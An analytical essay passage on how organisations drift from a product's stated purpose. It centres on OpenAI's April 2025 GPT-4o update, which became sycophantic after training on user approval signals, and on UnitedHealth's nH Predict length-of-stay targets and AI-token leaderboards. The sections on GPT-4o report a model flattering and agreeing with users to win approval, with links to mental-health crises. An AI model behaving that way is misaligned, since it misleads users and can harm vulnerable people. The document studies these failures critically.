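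The step was sensible, because a company that looks only at how impressive its product is can't tell whether people try it once and never return. Turley described the step under his own name, so this part is well attested. By April 2025, according to the Times, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. The newspaper names no source for that, but OpenAI says publicly that it watches these figures.

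In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." It calls its aim "healthy engagement."

Return visits are a better proxy than time spent, since a chatbot that answers a question in two minutes scores low on time spent, but the user may still return the next day. But a return visit counts the same whether ChatGPT solved the user's tax problem or the user wants to hear again that their idea is brilliant. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that took their side.

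OpenAI also had some evidence that heavy use is not always good for people. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month to learn whether ChatGPT's humanlike voice affected well-being. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use a chatbot more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it does show that more use is weak evidence of more benefit.

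### The April 2025 update in OpenAI's account

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Within a year, OpenAI released five major updates to it focused on personality and helpfulness. For a typical update, engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model, and then evaluate the result. The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new use of user feedback.

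The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This looked reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer. The main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, remained in place. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal's influence, and that each may have contributed. The worked example shows a similar effect when weight moves from the main reward to approval.

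OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks. The model generally did well on offline tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no launch test for excessive praise of ordinary users. Its researchers were studying related issues, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that work into a launch requirement.

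This gap is surprising because the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while." But the company had no measurement of sycophancy to inform the launch decision.

In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the model had just been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings and was likely to score well on them whether or not its answers had become more useful.

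The remaining check was a hands-on trial by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check." Some testers said the model felt slightly off. According to the company, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

Managers therefore had to choose between favourable test results and the testers' vague unease. They released the update, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call." Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the testers. That is easier to say in hindsight. A company that held back every release that some tester disliked would seldom release anything, and A/B tests exist partly to stop insiders' tastes from deciding. But the managers could have noticed that the good results, which covered things like mathematics and popularity,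 did not measure the tone that made the testers uneasy.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched the early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

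### Where the Times account differs

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a version that employees called HH stood out. The company was therefore choosing among several candidates, which selects more strongly for a proxy than a single comparison does.

| Point | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
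|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Users also returned daily more often (four employees) |
| Testers | The model felt slightly off, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy (three employees) |
| Cause | Several changes may have combined to weaken the main reward signal | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
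| Version restored | An earlier one with more balanced responses | A version from late March, called GG, that was also too sycophantic |

The second row matters most for judging the decision. If the testers named sycophancy before the launch, managers overruled a specific warning about something their own rules discouraged, not just an impression that the model felt off. Both accounts could be true, since staff can discuss a problem in a chat channel without recording it as a test result. The messages would probably settle the question, but they are not public.

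If the first row is accurate, this case is a direct example of a proxy failing. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and they reportedly rose for a version that it soon judged unfit for use. OpenAI's post-mortem confirms only that the company looked at usage patterns, among other figures.

The last row depends less on unnamed sources. After the rollback, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too "sycophant-y and annoying." That includes at least one update before HH, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify GG as one of them. OpenAI had a good reason to roll back no further than GG, because an older version would have lost GG's gains in science, mathematics and coding. "More balanced" was also accurate compared with HH, but it meant that the company had measured its recovery against a version its own chief executive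 had criticized.

### One bad release or a longer drift

Undoing the April update removed the most extreme flattery but left much of the rest, so that update was probably not the whole problem. The best evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5 that August. On a set of prepared conversations, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. GPT-4o was therefore still sycophantic three to four times as often as GPT-5, even after the rollback.

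The card compares GPT-5 only with the latest GPT-4o, so these figures don't show whether GPT-4o became more flattering with each update or had been that way since its launch in May 2024. A score for the launch version on the same test would help to answer that.

Wall Street Journal reporting suggests that the problem began early. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a long-running division in the company between popularity and research. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, OpenAI trained the model from the start on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Employees called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization." The article also appears in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025).

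Versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. One person who worked on the model said the approach produced a "wow" bump in daily users. Engineers kept using it for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

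If this is right, the company had relied on user approval for about a year by the time of HH, and kept doing so because it had worked. The pattern resembles the later launches in the worked example of Goodhart's law, where approval rises a lot and quality only a little. But people might have preferred GPT-4o because it wrote more clearly, which a science test would not detect. The Journal's account also relies almost entirely on unnamed sources.

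It fits with OpenAI's description of the thumbs-up signal as new, because thumb ratings and choices between two answers are different data. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected thumb ratings for a couple of years and apparently not trained on them before.

The April release alone fits three of the four conditions for incremental displacement quite well. OpenAI had written down that its models should not flatter, the update passed OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI admitted that the result failed its standard. The fourth condition, a series of such changes, is hard to establish. Altman's remark points to one earlier step, and the Journal's sources describe a method that pushed in the same direction throughout. But nobody has published the test results for the other updates, so the record does not prove that ChatGPT became more flattering one approved step at a time.

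### Harm that averages did not show

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, or whether the people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI and some outside experts say that question is still open. Several families have sued the company, accusing it of putting engagement before safety.

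OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent, or about 1.2 million. The two groups may overlap. In an A/B test with 100,000 users per group, each group would include about 70 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if an update harmed all of them, the average rating would hardly change, and some of them would probably rate the update highly.

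A separate count of such conversations could have revealed a large increase, but in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material instead. The company already knew of the risk. Gretchen Krueger, who worked there on policy research, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She had tested OpenAI's technology in 2020 because users of Replika, a companion app built on it, were becoming dependent on their chatbots.

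### Reforms and the return of GPT-4o

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. It also promised that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. This last promise directly addresses the April decision, because a tester's unease would formally count in deciding whether to launch.

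The company also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery, but not if they keep enjoying it. In August it described a better aim: to measure "real-world usefulness over the long term" as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

OpenAI went further with GPT-5 by making a sycophancy score part of the reward signal, so training now discouraged flattery. The lower scores on the published test are good evidence that this worked, but they may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI does not say whether a different scorer graded the test. If the same one did, the model may have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that this scorer detects.

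Many users disliked the result. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day GPT-5 arrived, and within days it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as saying the company had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day. He estimated that "way under" 1 percent of users had an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot.

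Restoring GPT-4o was a reasonable response to customers who had suddenly lost a tool they used every day. But it meant OpenAI was again offering a model that had just scored nearly three times as sycophantic as the new one on the company's own test. OpenAI made this change publicly, unlike the earlier ones, and its customers knew what they were asking for.

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on a new test of emotional reliance, and from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on a new mental health test. The company built the tests from cases its existing models handled badly, so the gain looks larger than it would in ordinary use. Outside experts also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. A psychiatrist at Stanford University who helped compare the two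 models praised GPT-5's advice, but said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

### Code Orange and code red

In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users could choose a friendlier personality, and adults could later have erotic conversations. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

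That goal seems modest given ChatGPT's growth from 500 million weekly users in late April to about 800 million in October, or roughly 8 percent a month. If daily users had grown at the same rate, they would have increased by 5 percent in less than three weeks. Either growth had slowed sharply, as the Journal also reported, or the 5 percent was in addition to the growth that managers already expected.

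The message, as reported, describes a fall in users' enthusiasm as a fault in the safer version. For a team that has to win those users back by December, an obvious way is to make the chatbot more agreeable. This does not prove that OpenAI wanted a more flattering product. A chatbot can be too cold, and people who need help may stop using one that lectures them. The Times reports only one of the memo's goals, so the others may have included limits on sycophancy. Low's copy of the Journal article adds that OpenAI had also declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring, within about six months of the one over too little growth.

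On 1 December Altman raised the alarm to "code red," after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites people who said his memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* lists the memo's promises to users, including faster, more reliable answers and more personalization. To free up staff, Altman delayed other projects, including advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant.

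Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, acknowledged the code red on stage a week later. He described it as a push to improve certain areas of the models faster. Turley wrote publicly that he wanted ChatGPT to "feel even more intuitive and personal."

The evidence about user signals is narrower. In the text that Low reproduces, the Journal quotes Altman as asking in the memo for "better use of user signals" and says this was the way to achieve the company's first priority, a better model. As an example, Altman wrote that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena." The reporters took this as an instruction to rely more on one-click feedback. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Tangermann goes further and writes that OpenAI was doubling down on user feedback even if this made its models more sycophantic. Tangermann's account of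 the memo comes from the Journal, so it is not a second source.

The quoted phrase "better use" could also mean filtering out clicks that reward flattery, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The choice of LM Arena as a target is harder to defend. It ranks models by which answers people prefer, and according to the Journal, GPT-4o's success there had encouraged engineers to keep relying on user signals. A team could reach the top of that ranking by making ChatGPT more useful, more flattering or both, and the ranking would not show which.

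The deadline also put pressure on launch decisions. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some employees had asked for more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2, and that executives overruled them.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite protests from its remaining fans. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it every day. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to lose some devoted users, although few were left by then. OpenAI also gave users of the newer models controls for warmth and enthusiasm, partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o's style. These controls let people choose a tone openly, but a user who asks for more warmth may not expect more agreement too.

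OpenAI continued to have usage targets. Drawing on figures the company had shared internally, The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users, a milestone OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. In its public explanation of August 2025, OpenAI gave reasons for tracking return visits but no target number.

The written standard seems to have changed little. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the November 2026 version of the Model Spec with the previous one and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. A month earlier, the Hungarian technology article *Egy korszak véget ér* (PCWPlus) said OpenAI was increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should contradict users when there is good reason to. Users disagree about the results. After some people complained that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, a reporter for TechRadar's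 *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* tried five ways to make it flatter and agree, and concluded otherwise, though five trials by one person are weak evidence either way.

OpenAI has made its tests of emotional reliance more realistic. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes a test in which a simulated user keeps up a long conversation and reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI checks every answer instead of only the last, which could catch a chatbot that starts well and gradually gives in. But the test counts violations of OpenAI's policies, a limitation Mowshowitz also points out in *GPT 5.5*. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan may not violate any of those policies.

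*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's August report on the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, lists tests of mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm and factual errors, but none of sycophancy. The table gives the share of messages that broke the rules in the simulated conversations, which OpenAI deliberately made difficult.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
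|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 1.3% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 18.4% | 3.3% | 9.9% |

OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as largely comparable to the June version, apart from a statistically significant decline in performance on self-harm. It released the model anyway because online testing had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would keep monitoring. This was better evidence than the A/B test of April 2025 because it measured bad answers and not just user satisfaction. But as in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with a release after one kind of test raised concerns and another was reassuring.

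GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the self-harm evaluation than the version it replaced but much better than GPT-5.3 Instant, so whether the result looks like a decline depends on the baseline. Comparisons over a longer period are difficult. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test conversations keep changing.

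## Two workplace cases: nursing-home stays and token counts

OpenAI changed a product it had built, but most organizations use AI that somebody else developed or that a subsidiary supplies. Their managers can displace its purpose without changing the software, by changing what they expect employees to do with it. This happened over several years at the American insurer UnitedHealth, and patients bore much of the harm. Meta and Amazon ranked employees by how much AI they used and withdrew the rankings within months.

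### From a guide to a target

Older Americans can get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer gains when care costs less. Nursing homes are an obvious place to save. Skilled nursing facilities provide daily nursing or therapy after a hospital stay, and in 2022 the average stay in one cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

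Some of that spending was wasteful. For decades nursing homes had made money by keeping patients as long as possible, and many patients preferred to recover at home. A company called naviHealth offered to manage this care for insurers and share the savings. Its main tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of 6 million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will need to stay. NaviHealth described it as "a guide to help us inform providers, families and other caregivers."

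Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in four articles in 2023, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. They drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous. Several of these employees had found the tool helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to what happened after UnitedHealth's Optum division bought naviHealth in May 2020. The company hired many more clinical staff and standardized their training, which is normal for a growing business. But managers also began to question employees who asked for stays longer than the forecast.

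In 2022 naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 3 percent of the forecast days, and in 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1 percent. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so if the tool forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to no more than 101 days. It limited only stays that ran over the forecast, so a patient leaving too early never counted against the target.

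The change from 3 to 1 percent may have been less strict than it looks. The 2023 target included short stays, where a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. Suppose each of ten patients has a forecast of 10 days, and one goes back to hospital after two. Under a 1 percent target that counts this stay, the other nine can use 99 days, 10 percent more than their forecasts. Under a 3 percent target that leaves out short stays, they can use fewer than 93. The new rule might have given case managers more leeway, some of it from patients whose recovery had failed.

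Case managers ran the tool, assembled the records and recommended either more time or a denial of payment. Only a physician reviewer could issue a denial. UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1 percent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that nobody applied it to individual patients. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late.

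The forecast already had some influence on coverage decisions before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. In June 2019 it predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in concluding that she no longer qualified for coverage, and her insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying on day 17. She could not yet dress herself or use the bathroom alone. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative." UnitedHealth seems to have strengthened an existing habit of following the forecast by making it a performance goal.

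### How the target hides the forecast's errors

When an insurer stops paying for a nursing-home stay on the forecast discharge date, many patients leave around that date because they can't afford to stay. The records then make the forecast look accurate. A weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather because the forecast doesn't affect it.

Suppose three patients look the same to the tool, which forecasts 18 days for each. They actually need 12, 18 and 24 days.

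| | Days needed | Forecast | Stay if care follows need | Stay if payment ends at the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 12 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Patient B | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Patient C | 24 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| Average | 18 | 18 | 18 | 16 |

If patients receive care for as long as they need it, the forecast is wrong by four days on average. If payment ends on the forecast date, the average error in the records falls to two days because patient C's error disappears. The tool looks twice as accurate, but patient C has lost six days of necessary care.

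The error can also grow. If the company updates the tool with the new records, the next forecast for such patients is 16 days. Ending stays at 16 days lowers the average to 14.7. Repeating the process lowers it to 13.8, and the forecast gradually approaches 12, the number of days the healthiest patient needs. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened with nH Predict, because naviHealth would not give STAT the exact sources of its database. The original records were also an imperfect guide to need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that people leave nursing homes for reasons such as running out of money, so the tool is trained on those departures too.

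A defender of the target could reply that it covers a group, so patient C can use the six days that patient A doesn't. This is true in the example, where the three patients need 54 days in total and the tool forecasts 54. With enough patients and a forecast that is right on average, a company could meet the target without cutting anyone off.

A single case manager has too few patients for that. One told STAT of having 27 at a time. If those patients needed 12, 18 or 24 days with equal probability, and each stayed exactly as long as necessary, chance alone would put the group over a 1 percent limit about 45 percent of the time and over a 3 percent limit about 28 percent of the time. Chance would hardly matter in company-wide data, but the documents STAT obtained included a target for an individual employee and month-by-month results. A case manager over the limit could do little to speed up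 patients' recovery but could stop asking for extensions.

Appeals can reveal errors that length-of-stay figures don't show. NaviHealth tracked appeals, but former employees said managers treated them as a performance problem. At one meeting in 2023, a supervisor showed that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays, and Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many appeals. Patients who won an appeal often soon faced another denial. Gloria Bent overturned two denials for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, but lost the third within days. He went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him to hospital with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth said it asked about appeals to improve its service. It said it might issue another denial after an appeal because an obstacle to going home had since been removed or because it disagreed with the appeal decision.

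### What the denial figures measure

The best-known figures come from *Refusal of Recovery*, a report that the Democratic majority staff of the Senate subcommittee wrote from insurers' data. The figures measure how often UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, initially refused requests for care after a hospital stay.

| Requests refused by UnitedHealthcare | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
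| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All care in facilities after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

The public could see only the figures in the last row, which barely changed. The other increases are large, but they concern patients the insurer refused to admit, while the 1 percent target applied to patients already in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that nH Predict did not decide admissions, but one current and one former employee told STAT that naviHealth had used the tool to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. NaviHealth began managing these requests for UnitedHealthcare in 2021, while the insurer was also automating other parts of its reviews, so the figures do not isolate the tool's effect.

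The claim that nH Predict has a "90 percent error rate" is weaker. It comes from a lawsuit alleging that over 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed (Ars Technica, *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care*, 2023). The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed (Potter, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, 2026). On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90 percent is likely too high for denials in general. But many people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know how.

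The 0.2 percent appeal rate is also hard to reconcile with other data. STAT found that Medicare Advantage members filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the ending of rehabilitation services in 2022. If only 0.2 percent of denials led to an appeal, insurers would have ended such services more than 113 million times that year, in a programme with about 31 million members.

Federal inspectors have better figures for admissions. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that 19 insurers refused 12 percent of requests for skilled nursing in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 percent of those refusals and won 95 percent of the appeals, so insurers reversed at least 17 percent of all the refusals. Some of the reversed refusals may have been reasonable until the doctor sent more information. NaviHealth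 refused 14 percent of the requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97 percent of those that were appealed.

Reviewing a sample of all denials, appealed or not, avoids the selection problem. The same inspectors did this for 2019 denials and found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. The sample covered all kinds of care and predates the targets, so the 13 percent figure isn't an error rate for nH Predict. But it shows that the error rate among all denials can be far below the reversal rate among appeals.

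Comparable figures for stays that insurers cut short were still missing in 2026. Two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that July to ask how many notices ending nursing-home coverage it had issued, how many patients appealed successfully, and how soon those patients received another notice.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for 19 days of physical therapy, and his family then spent about $150,000 on his care until he died in July 2023. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in November 2023 that accuses UnitedHealth of using nH Predict in place of doctors. The company has said the lawsuit has no merit.

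Federal law blocked several of the claims, but those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. Both depend on UnitedHealthcare's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court therefore has to compare what the company did with what it promised in writing, but does not have to decide whether the forecasts were good.

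The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's goals and use, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and the performance evaluations and pay of the staff who recommended when care should end. Some of these documents go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool. UnitedHealth can keep the source code private. The court left open the central question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

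The plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance, because they were promised reviews by clinicians. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company had known of their argument for years. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, aimed for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, and the court has since moved some of the earlier deadlines.

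### Ranking employees by tokens

AI providers often charge by the token, a small unit of text, so an employer can easily count how many each employee uses. Meta and Amazon had leaderboards that ranked staff by this number, treating it as evidence that staff were adopting AI. Some employees reportedly gave AI tools useless tasks to raise their totals. The companies withdrew the rankings in 2026.

The token counts, like the help desk's records of closed requests, were accurate. But they were a poor measure of work because the same task can use very different numbers of tokens. Suppose one programmer asks a model to fix a bug and uses 20,000 tokens. Another has an AI agent reread a 200,000-token codebase 50 times, which uses 10 million. The second programmer ranks far higher even if both produce the same fix. An employee could also climb the ranking by using tokens without producing anything.

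Supporters of counting tokens argue that it helped hesitant staff to begin. This is reasonable, because people can't judge a tool they have never tried, and some will put off trying it unless a manager shows interest. Going from no tokens to 20,000 may teach an employee a great deal, but it adds far less to a ranking than going from 1 million to 10 million, which may teach nothing new. A company that wanted to encourage beginners could count how many people had used AI for a real task that month, and stop counting once most of them had. To find out whether a ranking helps, it could introduce one in only some teams and check whether beginners there were still using the tools after it ended.

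The token leaderboards fit the definition of incremental displacement less well than the nursing-home case, because they rewarded waste from the first day. They may still have done some good early on, when employees differed mainly in whether they had tried AI at all.

### Why the rankings ended sooner

All three companies could have dropped their targets quickly. The main difference was who the mistake harmed. Meta and Amazon wasted their own computing and working time on useless tasks. If 10,000 employees each wasted $20 of tokens every working day, the company would lose about $50 million a year. UnitedHealth, by contrast, saved money whenever a nursing-home stay ended sooner, whether or not the patient was ready to leave. Patients and their families paid for further care themselves or went without it.

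The wasted tokens were also easier to see than the harm from early discharges. A company that suspects its employees of padding their totals can look at what they asked the AI to do. A patient who leaves a nursing home too early may fall at home a week later, and naviHealth's staff said they often didn't know what happened to people after discharge. The families knew, but each saw only one case, and many had never heard of the algorithm. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents patients in Wisconsin, said she often found the tool's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it routinely shared the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

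Publicity probably matters less than these differences, because UnitedHealth had plenty of it. STAT's first article appeared in March 2023, and the Senate inquiry began that May. In November 2023 naviHealth relaxed some of its rules for admissions, a change it attributed to an internal review. From January 2024, federal rules barred insurers from relying on an algorithm that ignores a patient's individual circumstances. But UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9 percent of requests for skilled nursing in June 2024, slightly more than in 2022. In their July 2026 letter, the senators were still asking which predictive tools the company used and how it kept them from unduly influencing its clinicians.

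## Telling drift from a deliberate or legitimate change of purpose

The nursing-home case also fits a simpler explanation than drift. UnitedHealth may have bought naviHealth to shorten stays, and its managers may have set the targets knowing what would follow. The court ordered the company to hand over documents on the savings it expected, which may show whether this is true. Similar doubts arise with any product that no longer serves its stated purpose, because outsiders can list the decisions but seldom know the intentions behind them.

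An apparent change of purpose has four main explanations besides drift. Leaders may have chosen the new goal knowingly, the stated purpose may never have governed the product, the organization may have been right to take up a new goal, or unrelated decisions may look like a trend only in hindsight.

### Four rival explanations

In 2023, the writer Cory Doctorow gave the best-known account of a deliberate change, which he called "enshittification." A company first treats its platform's users well to attract them. Once they find it hard to leave, it makes the service worse for them and better for business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. When those customers depend on the platform too, the company keeps most of the value for itself. Good service was only ever a way to gain users, so the company has not lost sight of its purpose. Doctorow thinks companies behave like this when competitors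 and regulators are too weak to stop them.

Small steps are consistent with Doctorow's account, since a company that wants to exploit its users without losing them would also go slowly. A document in which managers predict the harm and accept it would be better evidence of intent.

If the staff worked toward a different goal from the beginning, the stated purpose was never displaced. Frances Walter's loss of coverage in 2019, for example, suggests that naviHealth used its forecast as more than a guide even before the targets existed. An investigator can check what the original goal was by looking at the earliest budgets, targets and bonuses.

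An organization can also be right to take up a new goal. The classic case of goal succession is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which raised money for polio patients and helped pay for Jonas Salk's vaccine. When a large trial showed in 1955 that the vaccine worked, the foundation had nearly achieved its purpose. The sociologist David Sills studied its volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), while its future was undecided. He thought the foundation would probably find a new goal, partly because many volunteers already valued it for more than the fight against polio. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would turn to birth defects and arthritis.

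The foundation had largely finished its old task, and it told its donors about the new one, so they could stop giving if they disagreed. A sceptic could still say that it was only trying to survive, like Michels's socialist party. The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, is a less favourable example. According to a 1955 study by Sheldon Messinger, it lost much of its support after Congress created Social Security, and its leaders turned to social events and selling products such as vitamins.

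The last explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had been told that one of them had happened rated it more likely than people who had been told nothing did. What people had been told also affected which facts in the passage they thought mattered. Someone who knows how a product turned out may likewise pick out the decisions that seem to lead there.

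A complete list of decisions about a product is much better evidence of drift than a selection. Suppose a company makes 40 decisions, of which 20 favour revenue and 20 favour users. A critic could write a convincing history of decline by citing only the 20 that favour revenue. If a complete list instead showed that 30 of the 40 favoured revenue, chance would be a poor explanation, because 40 coin tosses give 30 or more heads only about once in 900 tries. Real decisions are not independent like coin tosses, so the exact figure means little.

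### Lindblom's defence of small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy through a series of small changes. He argued that officials cannot follow the textbook method of settling their goals, listing every option and choosing the best, because they don't know enough and people disagree about the goals. Instead, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. They can predict the effects of a small change fairly well, learn from the result and correct a mistake before it becomes serious.

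Lindblom also thought that people often discover what they want by choosing between actual policies. If so, a purpose written before launch is only a first guess, and a company that holds to it rigidly may ignore what it has learned from users.

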